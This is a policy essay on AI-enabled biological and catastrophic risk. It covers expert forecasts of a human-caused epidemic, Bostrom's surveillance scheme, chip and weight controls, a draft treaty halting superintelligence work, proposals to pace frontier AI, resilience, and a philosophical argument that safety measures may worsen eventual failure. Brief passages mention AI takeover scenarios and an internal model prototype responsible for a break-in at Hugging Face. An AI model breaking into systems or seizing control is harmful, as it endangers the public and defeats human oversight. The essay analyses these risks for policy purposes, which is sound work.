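Predictions about how the first attack will happen also don't give the probability that one will. They could all be correct whether the attack comes next year or in forty years. And the threshold of 50 deaths is 2,000 times lower than the one in the epidemic forecast, so even an accurate account of the first major attack might be of little use in predicting how a much larger one would happen.

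### How reliable the forecasts are

Nobody can check a forecast of a rare catastrophe the way weather forecasters check their daily forecasts. The chance of fifty years without a human-caused epidemic of the kind in the study is 86 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, and 47 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one.

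The economist Ezra Karger works on these surveys at the Forecasting Research Institute. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he acknowledges that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

The epidemic study's own forecasts show signs of this difficulty. The experts' median risk estimate was higher if AI did well on a virology test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. One would expect the reverse, because a good test score doesn't guarantee useful help in the lab. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign of broader abilities that would apply to worse viruses than influenza. But the gap is small and may be noise.

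The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the respondents said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A government that accepted the lower figure might reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

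In an earlier tournament, described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 1 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.01 per cent. The experts expected more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000.

Experts have overestimated this kind of danger before. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so the forecast arguably came true, but nothing happened on the scale people usually fear from such weapons. A vague question makes the answer hard to learn from, which is a good reason to specify the year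 and the number of deaths, as the epidemic study did.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Most participants in the epidemic study did not expect any model to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also gained a second ability from the study, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Most of the experts had expected the study's abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

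Forecasters overestimated how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, so their forecasts of harm are not necessarily too low as well. Before Hong and colleagues finished their trial, Parry and colleagues asked the 77 respondents to predict its results. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent. The superforecasters were the most accurate, but their median of 16 per cent was still about three times the actual rate.

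A forecast of harm depends on how quickly AI improves and how much each improvement helps an attacker. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI improves and, at least in this trial, overestimated how much the improvements help attackers. These errors partly offset each other, and nobody knows which is larger.

After the respondents learned the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. However, the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group.

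Parry and colleagues ran their survey after o3 had matched the virologists, the condition under which the earlier panel's median forecast was 1.5 per cent. Their question was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. Yet their panel's initial median was 0.3 per cent, no higher than the earlier panel's overall forecast. The panels had different members, and the later one may have assumed that safeguards would remove some of the risk. The earlier panel may also have read too much into a test score.

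Experts' estimates of the share of risk that safeguards remove may be more reliable than their estimates of the risk itself. An expert who overestimates every probability by a factor of two will still get the right share, because the error cancels when one probability is divided by another. So the study is better evidence that screening and model safeguards would remove much of the risk than that the remaining risk is 0.4 per cent.

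The error doesn't cancel if experts have overlooked some routes altogether. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main weakness of risk analysis for advanced AI is that analysts can't list the catastrophes they should assign probabilities to, and tend to expect only the kinds that have happened before. It proposes inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. The epidemic study partly avoids this problem by asking about an outcome, which includes every route to it, foreseen or not. But experts still have to estimate the outcome's probability from the routes they can imagine. If they missed a route that requires neither jailbreaking a model nor ordering DNA, the remaining risk is higher than they thought, and the safeguards remove less than 89 per cent of the risk AI adds.

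## Positions on restricting technology when prevention is incomplete

The experts forecast that good safeguards would still leave some of the risk of a human-caused epidemic. People who accept that a few attempts will get past such safeguards disagree about what to do. Some would watch everybody closely enough to stop those few. Others would keep the capability in a small number of hands, refuse to build it, slow it down, or prepare to survive its misuse. They differ mainly over how many failures the world could survive and how much harm the restrictions would do.

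### Watching everyone

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is a scheme for stopping people whom punishment doesn't deter. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras facing in all directions. AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs faces and naked bodies, and other monitors watch the officers.

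Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person each year. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer took five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would require only about 230,000 officers on duty each day.

The case for the scheme is strongest for a technology like "easy nukes", because controls on knowledge and materials would already have failed and only people's actions would be left to control. But the scheme would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million made an attempt, there would be 8,000 attempts, and keeping the chance of even one success below 1 per cent would mean missing no more than one attempt in 800,000. A single country that refused to take part could make this impossible.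 Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to develop powers like the Panopticon, and that this reason is as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he offers no verdict on whether the world should, on balance, build them. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong government without looking for new dangers, and that extreme cases make bad law. Hanson also says that nobody has shown him data in which small groups do increasing damage over time. He quotes Sandberg, who in 2018 found no strong trend of this kind and found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon had about the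 same theoretical lethality per dollar.

Sandberg's comparison is decent evidence that the world had not been growing steadily more vulnerable up to 2018. It provides little evidence about Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one bad invention, and none about AI agents that can break into a hardened network for $168.

Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic, doubts that a government with such powers would use them to protect people. He points out that economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because they benefit a small, politically active group. A state that could see everything might ignore a pandemic, or even start one, if that helped it keep power. Tabarrok would rather rely on vaccines and protective equipment. Bostrom's defenders reply that if masks and vaccines were enough, the technology would not be one that devastates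 civilization by default. This reply is true by definition, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide before it knows which kind of technology it faces.

The gravest danger is that surveillance could make a tyranny permanent. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Past tyrannies have often fallen to foreign armies or to opponents who organized in secret, but under a worldwide Panopticon there would be no foreign armies and no way to organize in secret. Suppose a lasting tyranny would be as bad as the devastation prevented. A scheme that cut the yearly chance of devastation from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would be worth having only if it added less than 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of tyranny. If the yearly chance of devastation were 0.01 per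 cent without the scheme, hardly any added danger of tyranny would be acceptable.

The case for worldwide surveillance depends on how likely an "easy nukes" technology is and how soon it might arrive. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the costs and benefits and concludes that such surveillance is not currently a good idea. Bostrom doubts that waiting to build it until the danger is obvious would work. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades and managed only limited disarmament.

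### Keeping the capability from most actors

Watching a few thousand data centres is much less intrusive than watching 8 billion people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI as they treat materials for weapons of mass destruction, and keep it from terrorists and small pariah states. They propose three kinds of control:

- Governments would track high-end AI chips, through shipping records, inventories and features in the chips that report their location.
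- Developers would guard the weights of their most advanced models against theft.
- AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, as DNA companies screen orders.

This strategy is modeled on the nuclear record. Most states have a lot to lose and can be deterred, so the strategy only has to stop people who can't be deterred, and they have rarely had the resources of a state. Training a leading model takes so many chips that a terrorist group could hardly do it unnoticed.

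Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a form of deterrence between superpowers that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing the rival's data centres. They think this already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. But the threat works only if each state can see what its rivals are doing and knows which actions would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveilling rival projects and defining the thresholds for escalation among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. A state that misjudged a rival's data centre could start a war.

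The controls on terrorists have a different weakness. The cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. If it falls by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in four years, and the controls would have to reach thousands of organizations instead of a handful. Somebody may also publish the weights long before then.

The United States began restricting access to new models in June 2026, though it had said it wouldn't require licences. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models and ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make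 Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which came back on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The liberal Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute seldom agree, but they describe the result in nearly the same words. The Center calls it an emerging system of de facto licensing, and Cato (2026) calls it a "licensing system in disguise". Cato objects that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation, after officials had, according to Anthropic, tested the model and assured the company it was safe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should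 Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted such a regime when the president signed the order. The framework was still unpublished by October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

These events show that a government can take a closed model off the market within days. It is unknown whether this prevented any misuse. RANE warns that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models, in which case attackers would have more alternatives. Limits on release also do not cover models a company uses only internally, such as the prototype mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

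### An agreement not to build it

Relinquishment goes further and tries to ensure that nobody has the capability. The most detailed proposal for relinquishing superintelligence is a draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop work towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely, while people kept the AI applications they already had. The agreement would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the outside estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10^22.

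The parties wouldn't trust each other, so much of the draft is about verification. Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be kept at declared sites where inspectors could check their use. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at best. Sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. A small hidden cluster is therefore not much of a threat by itself, and a large one uses enough electricity to be noticed.

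A ban on large training runs would fail if researchers learned to produce the same capabilities with less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a run that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below the ban's threshold in a little over four years. The draft therefore also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This prohibition is the least convincing part of the draft, because research needs only people and modest computers, and the history of encryption shows how badly governments control ideas. MIRI's researchers believe their proposal would have been technically sufficient if adopted when they wrote it, but they admit that progress in AI could undermine it and that the political will didn't exist.

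The case for halting development of a superintelligence doesn't depend on knowing what it could do. If we expect any list of its options to be incomplete and any containment to have an unnoticed flaw, we have good reason not to build it. Large training runs are also visible enough to police, but demand for them is high. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states see AI as a way to military dominance and that voluntary industry pauses can't change this.

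Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a halt is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. His concern about authoritarian states is a much weaker objection to an agreement that includes China than to an American pause. The main disagreement is over his belief that safe AI is possible. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that anyone is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek a deal with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research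 as slowly as possible without losing the race.

### Buying time

Differential technological development is Bostrom's term for a strategy in which governments and companies slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. The strategy is based on the premise that the dangerous technologies will probably arrive eventually, so it is easier to reconcile with the technological completion conjecture than a permanent ban is.

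Protection that people are actually using has to come first, because a single release of a virus may be enough to cause an outbreak, and a vaccine that exists only in a laboratory can't stop it. Cost also matters. Tabarrok suggests that if an attacker could infect people for $5 each, the defence might need vaccines at $1 a dose. Another problem is that many technologies are both dangerous and protective. Claude's attack on HAWK exposed a weakness before anyone relied on the scheme, but the same skill could break a scheme already in use.

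In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued that trying to prevent the spread of AI capabilities would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell. But a capability usually appears in a leading model some time before it reaches cheap, widely available ones. Toner calls this gap an adaptation buffer and wants society to use it to prepare. Anthropic tried to do this by releasing Mythos early to selected defenders.

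A buffer is long enough if defenders can put their protection in place before it ends. The AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking, which is plenty of time to update a web browser but much too little to replace old control systems in a power station. Defenders can start early, or governments can lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread of the capability.

Slowing down the leading companies doesn't by itself lengthen the buffer between them and their imitators. If both arrive four months later, the gap stays the same, although everyone has four more months for general preparation. If only the leaders slow down, the imitators catch up, and a four-month delay could use up a four-month buffer. The loss may be smaller, because imitators partly depend on copying the leaders' models, but it still matters whether everyone slows down or only one company does.

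Amodei wants legislation to pace everyone, at least in the United States. He proposes five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones.
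5. Government and industry would pace development at the frontier, and the government could block a release, or an internal training run, that posed an unacceptable risk.

He does not claim that this makes misuse impossible. He writes that risk can never be exactly zero but that the right choices can make it very small, though he does not give a number.

Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and easing off the accelerator instead of stopping.

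Several researchers have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what such measures would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026) studied the waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) studied a limit on the share of computing that companies spend on making AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
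|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late while other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland), 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
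| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

The training delay has so little effect because the researchers keep working. By the time the run starts, they have better methods to use in it, which recovers most of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new generation, but researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse. The cap has the largest effect because it reduces the research itself.

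Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates his waiting period would give about four months. Larsen and Dean think even the year gained from the cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate something more durable. Lifland thinks many years are needed, far more than America's lead over China, so he sees no way to make the risk very small without an international agreement.

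All these figures come from one model, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. The model assumes that AI will speed up AI research enormously, and an estimate of a few days or months is no more reliable than that assumption. If progress depends more on slow experiments or on people, the same measures might delay it by a different amount and would be less necessary.

Amodei admits that being ahead makes it easier to pull the industry towards safer practices, but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that if the best practices are still badly inadequate, spreading them does not justify racing. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them should not protect a company from being sued for negligence.

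### Surviving what gets through

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond aligning models and keeping them from spreading. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say that it "must become central". They accept that AI will transform society but think that people and organizations will set the pace. In their view, many AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

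Measures against an epidemic show how much imperfect protection can achieve. Suppose that each person with a new virus would infect *R* others, and that clean air, masks and similar measures prevent a fraction *f* of infections. The outbreak shrinks if

*R* × (1 − *f*) < 1

For a virus with an *R* of 3, the measures have to prevent just over two-thirds of infections to bring *R* below 1. Three independent measures that each prevent 40 per cent would leave 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, of infections and bring *R* down to 0.65. The measures work even if nobody knows who made the virus or how. They also don't have to be close to perfect, whereas a filter on an AI model that stopped only 40 per cent of requests would be nearly worthless.

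Many such defences also need no central authority or treaty. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as better ventilation, early detection of outbreaks and software that is provably free of certain bugs. Clean air protects a building's occupants even if the government is incompetent or hostile. Such defences directly address the fear that the Panopticon would lead to tyranny.

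Somebody has to pay for defenses such as clean air everywhere before an attack, and governments often act only afterwards. The United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Waiting for a disaster works tolerably well when the first one kills a planeload of people, but would work terribly if the first one killed a tenth of the population. Decentralized measures also leave gaps, since people who can't afford clean air, or don't want it, keep the virus spreading. To stop a virus with an *R* of 15, similar to measles, the measures would have to prevent more than 93 per cent of infections.

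Resilience helps least against an AI system that takes control, because recovery requires people who are free to carry it out, and a system cleverer than the defenders could attack the recovery as well. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such a system is close. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended problems, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. Society has time to adapt if they are right, but very little of the adaptation would be finished in time if the AI Futures Project is right.

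### Whether leaky restrictions are pointless

A common objection to any restriction is that determined actors will get around it, that only determined actors are dangerous, and that the restriction will therefore burden everyone else without any benefit.

The first premise is true of some determined actors and false of others, because a determined actor can still lack the skill, materials or time to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo was determined and rich, but its biological weapons failed.

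Suppose that, without a restriction, determined actors would succeed once a year on average. A restriction that stops half of all attempts would halve the expected number of successes over ten years, from ten to five, and double the average wait for the first, from one year to two. The chance of at least one success in those ten years would barely change, falling from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. If each success is a serious crime that society can survive, the restriction prevents half of the harm. If the first success ends civilization, the restriction delays it by an average of one year, which is useful mainly to people with a plan for that time. If only one success in a thousand years were expected without the restriction, the same restriction would cut the ten-year risk of catastrophe from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

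The objection is therefore correct only when someone is almost certain to misuse the technology despite restrictions, a single success would be fatal, and extra time wouldn't help. Bostrom's "easy nukes" might meet all three conditions, but most real technologies don't.

The harm from a leak also depends on what leaks. Someone who smuggles 1 per cent of a country's AI chips gets only 1 per cent of its computing power, whereas one published copy of a model's weights can supply everyone. A restriction on physical goods can therefore leak for years and remain mostly effective. Khawam (2026) accordingly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

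An incomplete restriction can do more harm than good if it hinders defenders more than attackers, as the old limits on exporting encryption did. The same could happen if a government kept the best AI models from the people who repair software and an equally capable open-weight model appeared the next month. The objection is much stronger in this form because people can check whether each restriction hinders defenders more than attackers.

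### Whether safety makes the eventual failure worse

An argument by three philosophers implies that imperfect safeguards on AI may do harm because they work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling in the end. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would fall from a height that might kill her instead of one that might break a bone. They think that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk, and set out four premises:

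1. A safety failure will occur. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Cappelen and colleagues present the argument that we shouldn't provide the safety measures as a puzzle, and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

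A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which failures occur, and let the damage that a failure would do grow at a yearly rate *g*. The expected damage of the first failure, compared with that of a failure today, is

*h* ÷ (*h* − *g*), as long as *h* is greater than *g*

In this model, if the yearly failure rate *h* is 0.5 and the yearly growth rate of damage *g* is 0.2, the average wait for the first disaster is two years and its expected damage is 1.7 times that of a failure today. Safeguards that halve *h* to 0.25 double the wait to four years, but they also triple the expected damage, to five times that of a failure today.

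Failure is eventually certain in the model because the yearly risk, *h*, stays constant. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever occurs is only about 19 per cent, and the first premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast. They argue that the risk cannot fall below some minimum, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that precise control is much harder to achieve than random destruction. Even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, they add, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. They may be right that there is a minimum, but the bounded-risk claim requires only that the total risk be small over fifty years or a century, which is possible even if the yearly risk never reaches zero.

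The second premise judges a policy by the first failure, though people care about all of them. Cappelen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Obviously we should save the village. They reply that real later attacks are not certain, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. Acting on their argument would therefore mean letting the 2,000 villagers die in the hope that this would frighten the world into preventing a larger disaster. The Grand Canyon collision did have this effect on air safety, but the nuclear scares of the Cold War produced only partial disarmament.

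The premises stop applying once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, as Cappelen and colleagues partly acknowledge in a note. After that, a failure can't get much worse unless the AI does something worse than killing, so delay gives people more years to live.

The third premise separates safeguards that help AI grow more powerful from those that don't. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterile surgical instruments and locked doors, which don't make later accidents bigger. By the same reasoning, their argument doesn't apply to DNA screening or clean air, since neither makes the next virus more dangerous. A filter that makes a powerful model safe enough to sell is much more like the chalk, because the sales help pay for a stronger model. Safety research inside a company racing to build superintelligence has the same problem, and Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic.

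A measure that slows the growth of AI's power has the opposite effect. If safeguards halve the failure rate to 0.25 and a speed limit also halves *g* to 0.1, the expected damage of the first failure returns to 1.7 times, and the average wait is still four years instead of two. Cappelen and colleagues allow for something similar in their story of the climber. Handles fixed to the rock would help her climb higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so handles might be a good idea even though chalk was not.
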